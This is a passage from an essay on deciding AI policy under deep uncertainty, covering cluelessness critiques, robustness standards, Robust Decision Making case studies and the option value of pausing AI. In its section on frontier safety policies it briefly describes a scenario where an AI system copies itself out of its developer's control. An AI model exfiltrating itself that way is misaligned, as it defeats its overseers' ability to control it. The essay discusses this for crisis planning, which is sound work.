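The remaining approach is capacity-building, which means putting wiser and better-informed people in a position to act later. Some forms are conspicuous, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI policy. DiGiovanni's example is helping the United States win the AI race, which might strengthen liberal democracy but also raise the risk of misalignment. Saving money and doing research discreetly are less conspicuous, but he thinks they can backfire too. Other donors might copy the saver and neglect an urgent project. A researcher's findings might draw attention to a worse plan than the one people would otherwise have followed. Some of the damage might become irreversible before anyone knows how to repair it.

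This objection matters most for AI policy because gathering information and keeping options open are both forms of capacity-building. Its force depends on how large the side effects could be. In the earlier example, running a test before deciding whether to halt AI was worth 45 on average, while carrying on and halting were each worth 0. If the test also had side effects worth between −60 and +60, its value would lie between −15 and 105, and it would no longer rank above the other two options under maximality. With side effects between −40 and +40, its value would lie between 5 and 85, so it would still rank above them.

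Nobody can put limits like these on a test's effects for all time, but people can often make a reasonable estimate of its effects over the next ten years. For example, if the main danger is that the results leak and help a rival company, security specialists can judge how likely a leak is, and engineers can judge how much it would help the rival.

According to Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), DiGiovanni concedes that people might be able to compare some actions if they had much more evidence and better theories. That is a reason to hope that learning would help, but not every attempt to learn is necessarily worthwhile, since some could do harm before they produce any useful knowledge.

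### Acting on a best guess

Several critics reply that people should act on their best guess, because unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might kill them, they argue, yet people eat lunch without a theory of unknown considerations. DiGiovanni answers that the two cases differ in degree. People understand how food works and have eaten many sandwiches safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the missing details leads to the same conclusion about the sandwich. For AI control, the conclusion depends on which reasonable way of filling in the far future one chooses.

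If the difference is one of degree, there should be a point at which a best guess becomes arbitrary. Buhler's essay, written as a short story, looks for that point by ordering choices from clear to unclear. The first is a button that would certainly kill everyone. The second is a chance to stop a superintelligent AI from attacking humanity. Stopping it could backfire, because humanity might have survived the attack and been better prepared for later ones, but the characters consider that risk negligible. A much later choice is whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which might make it more suspicious of Russia. One character gives up well before any realistic choice and admits that she cannot say exactly where the border lies. Many AI safety measures would fall in the disputed middle, though a measure with a specific, near-term purpose falls closer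 to the clear cases than general efforts to improve the long-term future.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) considers a more pragmatic answer. If the argument is right, no choice is better than another, so people lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. Crisford is convinced by one of DiGiovanni's replies, which is that people also have reasons that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion. Someone who ignores unawareness and pursues a speculative plan may be acting against those reasons.

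### The 2026 critiques competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* and invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays.

The winning essay, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), shows that even a clueless person can sometimes rank actions. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, so your range for its probability runs from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if the statement is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither of the first two options beats the third on every probability in the range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 people in expectation whatever the statement's probability, so it beats saving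 one.

The same reasoning can support combining measures. Thornley cites an argument by Michael St. Jules that a portfolio of projects can be better than doing nothing on every worldview considered, even if no single project is. For example, a policy that pairs research with safeguards against its misuse might be defensible when the research alone is not.

Thornley goes further and recommends that clueless people choose the action that is best on one probability they consider reasonable. This is close to acting on a best guess. Clifton, one of the judges, objects that an action can be best on one reasonable view and terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be such an action, if leaving to campaign for a pause is better on another reasonable view. Thornley also proposed a quick test for ruling out bad actions but agreed in the comments that it didn't work.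 The coin toss example doesn't depend on that test.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding criticises maximality for being all or nothing. If a measure looks good on 99 reasonable probability estimates and bad on one, maximality gives the same result as if the estimates were evenly split. Vinding suggests that one action can be better than another to a degree, for instance by comparing the midpoints of their ranges. In the example with a 40–60% chance of helping, the sure benefit of 5 moves the midpoint from 0 to 5, which gives a slight reason to act. Clifton points out that a midpoint rule can reverse its ranking of two options when the same background consequences are added to both. DiGiovanni doubts that people can locate the ends of the range well enough to find a midpoint.

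Vinding and DiGiovanni also disagree about capacity-building. Vinding argues that unawareness strengthens the case for it, because much of its value comes from letting us act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that this benefit doesn't help if the side effects are larger. Vinding answers that large and uncertain side effects weaken the case without removing it. This seems right for anyone who accepts that justification comes in degrees.

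The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself; Clifton, who has written with him on cluelessness; and Mogensen, who had independently defended a similar view.

### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

Jesse Clifton proposes that people base their decisions on the effects they can weigh and set the others aside. Kollin and colleagues develop this into a theory they call bracketing. In the version they prefer, the donor looks for the largest group of people for whom the comparison is clear, meaning that adding anyone else would make it unclear. In the charity example, this group is the two sick children. The nets do more for them in total, so the donor should buy the nets. The theory holds that being unable to weigh the effects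 on future people shouldn't override a clear reason to save a child. It doesn't assume that those effects cancel out.

Bracketing is hard to apply because people can often group the effects in more than one way. Halting AI might clearly benefit people who would have died in a catastrophe and clearly harm people whom a new drug would have saved. If nobody can weigh the two groups against each other, bracketing gives no answer. It can also rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, although Kollin and colleagues argue that this need not lead to foolish choices.

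A further problem for research and testing is that the value of information can be among the effects to be set aside, as a commenter on Clifton's summary of the theory, *Bracketing cluelessness*, points out. Clifton and his colleagues don't yet have a full account of decisions in which people can learn something before their next choice, as they can in most decisions about AI.

Kokko (2026), in *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, reaches a similar view by comparing cluelessness to a horizon. Consequences beyond it still matter, but they cannot guide anyone's choices. Kokko tentatively favours slowing dangerous developments, building capacity and gaining knowledge, as bets that people will later be able to foresee more. DiGiovanni objects that we do know something about these distant consequences, but what we know points in both directions. Kokko would therefore need to show that ambiguous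 evidence should count for nothing.

Many moral views don't require people to estimate the total consequences of their actions. A pilot checks the fuel to protect the passengers, without estimating the effects on later generations. Similarly, a government may have a duty to protect its citizens, and a company a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. DiGiovanni himself stresses that cluelessness about total consequences leaves such reasons intact. These reasons are enough to justify a precaution against AI catastrophe if it makes people alive today safer without unreasonable sacrifice. They don't settle every case, because a precaution can also delay cures for people who are sick today.

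### What robustness can still mean

If DiGiovanni is right, no one can show that a measure is robust in the sense of improving the total value of everything that will ever happen. Analysts can still make a more limited claim if they specify which futures, what time period and whose interests it covers. For example, they might claim that a certain safety test does acceptably well in both the favourable and the dangerous world over the next 20 years, judged by the lives and health of people now alive.

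Other people can check and dispute a claim like this. A critic might add a third future in which the test results leak and start a race between companies. If the test does badly there, the analyst has to improve the test's security, show that a leak is very unlikely, or stop calling the test robust. Someone who cares equally about people in the distant future can accept the analyst's result for the next 20 years and still have no view on whether the test is good overall.

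## What does it take for an action to be robust?

A robust action does acceptably well in every future considered, even if it is not the best in any of them. People who agree on the futures can still disagree about what counts as acceptable, and decision theorists have proposed several standards. Five of them are easy to compare in the running example, where people can carry on, halt, or run a test and halt only if it reveals the dangerous world.

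| Action | Favourable world | Dangerous world | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Test first | +95 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

### Five standards

The strictest standard is dominance. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. This standard is hard to dispute and needs no probabilities, but it rarely decides between actions. In the example, no action dominates another, because carrying on is best in the favourable world, halting is best in the dangerous world, and testing first is second-best in both.

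Expected value does need probabilities, and it favours testing first as long as the chance of the dangerous world is between 5% and 95%.

Maximin favours the action whose worst result is least bad. By this standard people should halt, because halting can't do worse than 0 and testing first could lose 5. Even if the favourable world were worth a million instead of 100, maximin would still favour halting to avoid that loss, because it compares only the worst results.

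Minimax regret counts missed opportunities as well as losses. An action's regret in a given future is how far its result falls short of the best action's result in that future. Halting in the favourable world forgoes 100, and carrying on in the dangerous world loses 100 that halting would have saved. Testing first has the smallest maximum regret because it falls only 5 short of the best action in either world. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same standard to climate policy. It calculates each emissions policy's regret under different model structures and selects the policy with the lowest maximum regret, with average regret as an alternative.

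Robust satisficing requires an action to be good enough in every future, by a threshold the decision-makers choose. If they can accept a loss of up to 10, halting and testing first both pass, but carrying on fails. If they can accept no loss, only halting passes.

Carrying on is the single best choice under only one of the five standards, expected value, and only if the chance of the dangerous world is below 5%.

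### Insurance and no-regret measures

Testing first loses 5 in either world, much like an insurance premium. In the favourable world the test finds nothing, and in the dangerous world halting at once would have avoided the loss. Most robust actions do slightly worse in many futures but prevent large losses in a few. So a safety measure can be a good choice even if it later turns out to have been unnecessary.

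A no-regret measure has benefits that exceed its costs in every future considered, so even someone certain that AI will go well should want it. Testing first doesn't qualify, because in the favourable world it costs 5 and brings no benefit. It would qualify if the test also uncovered faults in existing software that were worth 8 to fix in either world. Testing first would then yield 103 in the unfavourable world and 3 in the favourable one, and dominate both alternatives.

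*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having whatever the probabilities within that range. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have proposed a list of no-regret policies for AI. Such measures are probably rarer than insurance, partly because companies and governments already have reasons to adopt the ones that pay for themselves.

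### Robust Decision Making

We can compare three actions in two worlds by hand, but the outcomes of real policies depend on many uncertain quantities. Around the turn of the millennium, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, which uses computers to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and find the ones in which it fails. Conventional analysis instead starts with a prediction and looks for the plan that suits it best. When people disagree about the prediction, they may argue indefinitely or adopt a plan that fails when the prediction turns out wrong.

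Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency review it.

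The agency and its constituents first framed the decision by discussing their goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties, such as the future climate and the price of imported water. The agency decided that the plan would count as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

The analysts then tested the plan in a computer model of the region's water supply, under 200 different futures up to 2030. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

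Next they looked for what the failures had in common. Three of six uncertain factors mattered: at least 10% less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3% in how much of it seeped into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

The fourth step was to revise the plan. In one version, the agency would take the same immediate actions but compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30.

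Adopting every proposed improvement immediately would have prevented almost all the failures but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose to combine the five-yearly checks with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures.

Most of the improvement in the chosen plan therefore came from a commitment to check and correct it. This worked in the model because water shortages develop over years. A similar commitment would help less with AI if a dangerous system could cause irreversible harm between checks.

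These are also results from a model, reported by the people who developed the method. The analysts did not estimate how likely each future was, so failing in 120 of 200 futures doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

### Is it rational to settle for good enough?

Lempert and his colleagues often present their method as a way to show decision-makers the trade-offs, but they also recommend robust satisficing as a way to choose. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether that recommendation is sound. They argue that the methods are too new to have a track record on policies whose effects take decades to appear, so the case for robust satisficing has to rest on argument.

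The main argument is about whether to act on best guesses. The philosopher John Broome recommends that climate policymakers estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. But a policy that is best under one estimate may be catastrophic under others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Analysts can compare policies by counting the reasonable estimates on which each does well, or the futures in which it does well. Counting gives every estimate or future the same weight, which looks very much like assuming that they are equally likely, and the method was supposed to avoid assumptions of that kind. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that if the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, then none of the reasonable estimates is the correct one, so counting them is not a claim about which is likely to be correct. This reply does not work for counting futures,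 as the water analysts did, because exactly one future will happen. Analysts can avoid counting by requiring a policy to succeed in every future, but then a single far-fetched future is enough to rule it out.

Mogensen and Thorstad look for the most defensible version of the rule by comparing the choice to an election with one voter for each reasonable probability estimate. Suppose 60% of voters favour a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, and 40% favour the tax alone. The combination wins. Now suppose the ballot lists two versions of the combination, one with larger subsidies, and its supporters split evenly between them. Each version gets 30%, and the tax alone wins although nobody has changed their mind. Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, prevents this. Robust satisficing does too, but only if what counts as acceptable doesn't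 depend on the other options available.

The version that survives therefore uses a fixed threshold, such as a minimum income per person. Users of Robust Decision Making more often define "good enough" as small regret, which depends on the other options. Its developers defend this by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for having passed up a better option.

In the running example, the difference can change which action comes out ahead. Suppose someone adds the option of speeding AI up, which yields +200 in the favourable world and −300 in the dangerous one. Few people would choose it, but it raises the best possible result in the favourable world from 100 to 200. The largest regret from testing first therefore rises from 5 to 105, while the largest regret from carrying on stays at 100. Minimax regret now favours carrying on over testing first, only because someone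 added a reckless option. With a fixed limit of 10 on losses, testing first still passes and carrying on still fails.

Fixed thresholds also account for catastrophes better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, no available choice would involve any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

Robust satisficing might also allow a government to choose a climate policy that is good enough but worse in every future than an alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the threshold only to exclude unacceptable options and then choosing among the rest on other grounds. In the running example, a limit of 10 on losses excludes carrying on, and we can then use expected value or regret to choose between halting and testing.

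They find no full justification for having a threshold. Approval voting may be better than asking each voter for a single favourite, but other voting methods need no threshold, and one of those may be better still. So the case against relying on one best guess is stronger than the case for settling for an option that is good enough.

### Which futures count, and where to set the threshold

A plan can look robust if analysts leave out futures in which it fails, or wasteful if they leave out futures in which it helps. Lempert and colleagues report a case in which a plan looked wasteful for this reason. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress passed a law under which the government would share the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the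 Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack.

RAND analysts varied that compensation from 0 to 100% of the uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors, and ran the model thousands of times. The law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

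The running example is just as sensitive. Suppose that in a third future, AI is dangerous but the test wrongly shows that it is safe. Testing first then yields −105, the loss from the catastrophe plus the loss from testing. Its largest regret rises to 105, so by minimax regret it is now slightly worse than both carrying on and halting. Its expected value changes much less. If the third future has a 1% chance, the favourable world has a 50% chance, and the test correctly detects the danger in the remaining 49%, the expected value falls only from 45 to 44.

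Someone using Robust Decision Making would revise the plan to address the missed danger. For example, developers could keep monitoring AI systems after the test and halt if trouble appeared. Suppose this reduces the value by another 5 in every future but limits the loss from a missed danger to 40 in total. The revised plan then yields 90, −10 and −40 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 40, compared with 100 for carrying on or halting, so it is again the best by minimax regret.

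The threshold matters as much as the list of futures. If the water agency had counted a plan as failing at 10% over the estimate instead of 20%, it might have found more failures and chosen a more expensive plan. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the developers of Robust Decision Making do not specify how small a "small regret" has to be, so decision-makers presumably have to set that threshold themselves.

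For AI, that choice involves a value judgement. A limit on losses alone allows halting, even though halting gives up all the benefits of the favourable world. Someone waiting for a cure might reasonably also insist on at least +50 in that world. Halting would then fail, and testing first would be the only action in the original example to pass.

### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is appealing when the worst case is human extinction. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows some exceptions, including cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. In a 2024 essay, he examines that exception in detail and treats AI as a possible example.

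The essay starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have outcomes they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it makes sense to take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which keeps people from guarding against every disaster they can imagine.

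The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. If that society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely dangers.

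Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with an unlimited aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He proposes that regulators make a rough comparison without probabilities, asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other and how much they would give up to avoid it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst cases differ greatly and regulators would give up little to avoid the worse one.

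In the original example, this supports testing first. Testing improves the worst case by 95 compared with carrying on and gives up only 5 in the best case, so planning for the worst is sensible. Halting improves the worst case by only 5 compared with testing and gives up 95 in the best case, so maximin is a poor guide in that choice.

If the test could miss the danger, choosing between testing and halting is much harder, because halting would improve the worst case by 105 but still give up 95. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. But he wants regulators to consider the best cases too, since a new technology may bring what he calls "miracles".

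### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have proposed applying these methods to AI for several years. In 2023, *Rebooting AI Governance* outlined a simulation in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, and a computer searches for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios. The essay sketched how this might work for fairness and existential risk but reported no results.

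*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the idea to the policies in which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, an AI system might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Existing policies contain no explicit trigger or response for this.

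Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for a crisis, but the company pays for the preparation. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where groups had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe, cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes.

The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority, which would publish crisis scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan that specifies what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has committed. Reviewers could then find gaps before a crisis, for instance if a cloud provider and an AI company each expected the other to shut a system down. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

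Mengesha cites Robust Decision Making as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, but runs no simulations. Plans in the registry would be tested for weaknesses against scenarios written by experts, so the registry's value would depend on which futures those scenarios included. Mengesha acknowledges that the set of scenarios could be too narrow and that companies or officials might influence it in their own interest. Organisations might also file plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out.

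RAND itself has tested responses to an AI crisis with people instead of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises built around a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, with observable triggers for changing plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

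The closest quantitative work concerns smaller harms. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) covers political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by AI in the media. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers used an algorithm to search for high-scoring combinations. To score a combination, they had a language model rewrite short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A second model, trained to match ordinary people's ratings, then estimated how severe and widespread the harm still was. The score also included experts' estimates of cost and the public's support for each measure.

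The results depended heavily on how the parts of the score were weighted. With equal weights, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures, but it selected many when reducing harm counted most. The study also tested a vast number of policies against only three stories for each harm, whereas Robust Decision Making tests a few policies against a vast number of futures. Finally, the ratings measure how much harm people perceive in a story, which may differ from how much harm a policy would prevent.

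Nobody appears to have done a full quantitative Robust Decision Making analysis of transformative AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal to start such work, says its author knows of no one doing it. The work is difficult partly because nobody has records of how safety measures affect advanced AI that compare with the decades of rainfall and groundwater records water planners can check a model against. A model of transformative AI could still help find the assumptions under which a measure fails, even if it could not predict what will happen. The proposal also warns that several organisations basing their plans on the same model would be more likely to fail in the same way.

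## When is it worth waiting to learn before an irreversible step?

Testing first did well in the running example partly because the test was quick and people could stop if the result was bad. Real tests take time and are sometimes wrong, and their results may not change what anyone does. Learning can still be very valuable under these conditions, but sometimes it is better to go ahead without it.

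### What knowledge is worth

In the example, carrying on yields +100 in the favourable world and −100 in the dangerous one, and halting yields 0 in both. If p is the probability of the favourable world, carrying on has an expected value of 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. Someone who cannot learn anything more should carry on if p is above one half and halt if it is below. Someone who will find out which world they are in before choosing will carry on only in the favourable one, so their expected value is 100p.

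The value of information depends on what an uninformed person would do:

- If p is below one half, the uninformed person halts and gets 0, so knowledge is worth 100p.
- If p is above one half, the uninformed person carries on, so knowledge is worth 100p − (200p − 100), or 100(1 − p).

In both cases, perfect knowledge is worth 100 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of the favourable world. That is 5 when p is 95%, 20 when p is 80%, and a maximum of 50 at even odds. People who are nearly sure gain little, because the answer would rarely change what they do. The symmetric uncertainty argument is therefore backwards. In this example, someone who thinks AI is exactly as likely to help as to harm has more reason to wait and learn than anyone else.

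Knowledge is worth most when carrying on and halting look equally good, and unequal stakes move that point. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, the two options are equal when the favourable world is about 91% likely. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would then value perfect knowledge at 50, compared with 5 when the stakes are equal.

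Suppose the test is right with probability q in either world, and people follow its result. At even odds, they gain 50q on average from carrying on when they should and lose 50(1 − q) from carrying on when they shouldn't, so the test is worth 100q − 50. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 30. If running the test reduces the payoff by 5, it has to be right more than 55% of the time to be worth running.

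A fairly accurate test can still be useless to someone with firm views. Imagine 1,000 situations in which the favourable world is 95% likely and the test is right 80% of the time. The test gives 190 false alarms in the 950 favourable cases and 40 true alarms in the 50 dangerous ones. After an alarm, the favourable world is still 83% likely, so with the original payoffs they should carry on. The test is worth nothing because neither result would change their decision. If catastrophe counts as −1,000, an alarm is a good reason to halt, and the test is worth 21.

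### Learning needs the ability to stop

A perfect test is also worthless if nobody can act on a bad result. At even odds, if development continues whatever the test shows, the average outcome is 0, and the test subtracts 5. Without the test, the ability to halt also adds nothing at these odds, because halting and continuing both average 0. Having both is worth 50 before subtracting the 5 for the test. If an attempt to halt succeeds only with probability s, the test adds 50s before that subtraction, so it is worth running only if s is above 10%.

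Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to them. In one of his models, developers have just built an AGI and don't know how dangerous it is. The initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such a test can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

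The best plan in this model makes the launch date depend on test results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Compared with planning without tests, this sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes makes it safer. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, the delay is usually no more than a year or two. It is this short partly because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who could gain very long lives from a successful launch. Someone who also cares about future generations would probably accept longer delays.

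### Steps that nobody can undo

Learning often means waiting, and waiting is especially valuable when one of the choices is irreversible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in a 1974 paper, as did Claude Henry in another that year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to logging. A conventional analysis picks the use with the larger expected benefit, but this overlooks that the authorities can still log a preserved forest next year and can't bring back one they have cut down.

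If people deciding whether to log a forest expect to know more about its value next year, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. This holds even if they don't mind risk, because they can log the forest if it turns out to have little value and keep it if it turns out to be precious. The prospect of learning therefore favours the choice that leaves more options open, which economists call the irreversibility effect. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

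Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that spends money it cannot recover, for instance on a specialised factory, gives up the chance to wait for news about demand. Dixit and Pindyck count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost, so a firm may do well to postpone a project that would make a profit on average. Economists call such opportunities real options, by analogy with financial options, which let investors buy an asset later without obliging them to.

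A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up the chance to wait in the same way.

Suppose that carrying on in the running example requires an irreversible step of this kind. People can take it now or wait until it becomes clear which world they are in. Waiting cuts the favourable payoff from 100 to 90, because the benefits arrive later. If the world turns out to be unfavourable, people never take the step and get 0. Waiting is then worth 90p, while committing now is worth 200p − 100. The two are equal when p is 100/110, or about 91%, so people should commit now only if the favourable world is more likely than that.

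This threshold depends on how much waiting reduces the favourable payoff and how bad a catastrophe would be. If waiting halves the favourable payoff, people should commit now whenever the favourable world is more than 67% likely. If waiting lowers that payoff by only 10, as before, but catastrophe counts as −1,000, they should wait unless they are more than 99% sure that the world is favourable.

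The value of waiting also depends on how likely the news is to arrive. For someone who puts the favourable world at 80%, committing now is worth 60. Waiting is worth 72 if the news arrives. If it doesn't, they will go ahead anyway, and waiting is worth only 52. They should therefore wait only if the news has at least a 40% chance of arriving. A promise to "study the problem" is a poor reason for delay if nobody can describe a finding the study might produce.

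### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, measures how much people who wait gain from learning in the meantime. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much people gain from being able to postpone the decision and learn, compared with having to act now or never.

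The waiting example shows the difference. The table assumes that a late catastrophe still costs 100.

| Chance of the favourable world | Commit now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 80% | 60 | 52 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| 95% | 90 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 5 | 0 |

At even odds, the value of learning equals the value of the option to wait, because the only reason to wait is to learn. At 80%, learning adds 20 to the value of waiting, but the option to wait is worth only 12, because waiting and learning is only 12 better than committing now. At 95%, people would still learn something useful by waiting, but not enough to make up for the delay, so the option is worth nothing.

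Confusing quasi-option value with Dixit and Pindyck's measure can lead to a wrong decision. Traeger's rule is to commit now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to take the step later without having learned anything. At 80%, these are worth 20 and 52, so the 60 from committing now is less than their sum of 72. Someone who compared the 60 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly commit. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is simpler to use because waiting is better whenever it is positive.

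A project can be worthwhile and still be worth postponing. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal probability, for an average net gain of 1. People who wait to learn the result, and invest only if the project will succeed, gain 3 half of the time, or 1.5 on average. Waiting is therefore better unless they value gains after the delay at less than two thirds of the same gains today.

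Researchers have only occasionally measured option values in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied cost of deciding now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of what people were willing to pay on average. Neither result transfers to AI, but they suggest that option values vary a great deal from case to case.

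### If the pause never ends

In the waiting example, people can always take the step later. A pause in AI development might be harder to lift. A permanent pause would deprive people of the benefits of the favourable world, so if the pause becomes permanent with probability r, waiting is worth only 90p(1 − r).

Someone who puts the favourable world at 50% should wait rather than commit now, as long as the pause has any chance of ending. People who are more optimistic about AI have more to lose from a permanent pause. Someone at 80% should wait only if r, the chance that the pause becomes permanent, is below about 17%, and someone at 90% only if r is below about 1%. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree on r and still disagree about whether to pause.

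Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could become permanent without anyone planning it. People might lose their nerve and postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Or the decision might always rest with people who are neither old nor seriously ill and would personally do better to wait a few more decades. By then, others in the same position may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

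The risk also depends on who is pausing. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause loses its effect once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it results from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He considers a tightly enforced international ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. Katja Grace's view that people would not forget about something so valuable suggests that permanence is less likely. Neither has data from a comparable pause, so any value of r is a guess. But governments can influence r. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless they renew it is probably easier to end than one that lasts until they all agree to lift it.

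### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turns option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the price as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this one recommends paying only a limited amount for time to learn.

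Postponing a decision does not always postpone irreversible steps. If countries study climate change before spending heavily to prevent it, as some people have argued they should, greenhouse gases accumulate during the research, and some stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Similarly, if a government puts off regulating AI until the evidence is clearer, companies may keep releasing open-weight models, and those releases are irreversible.

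The word "irreversible" also needs limits. Sunstein points out that time moves in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. He reserves the principle for harms that are both serious and extremely costly to reverse. He also thinks option value doesn't capture everything lost when a species dies out, because people lose something unique that they don't value in the way they value money. The same is surely true of human extinction, so a payoff of −100 or −1,000 can only crudely represent it.

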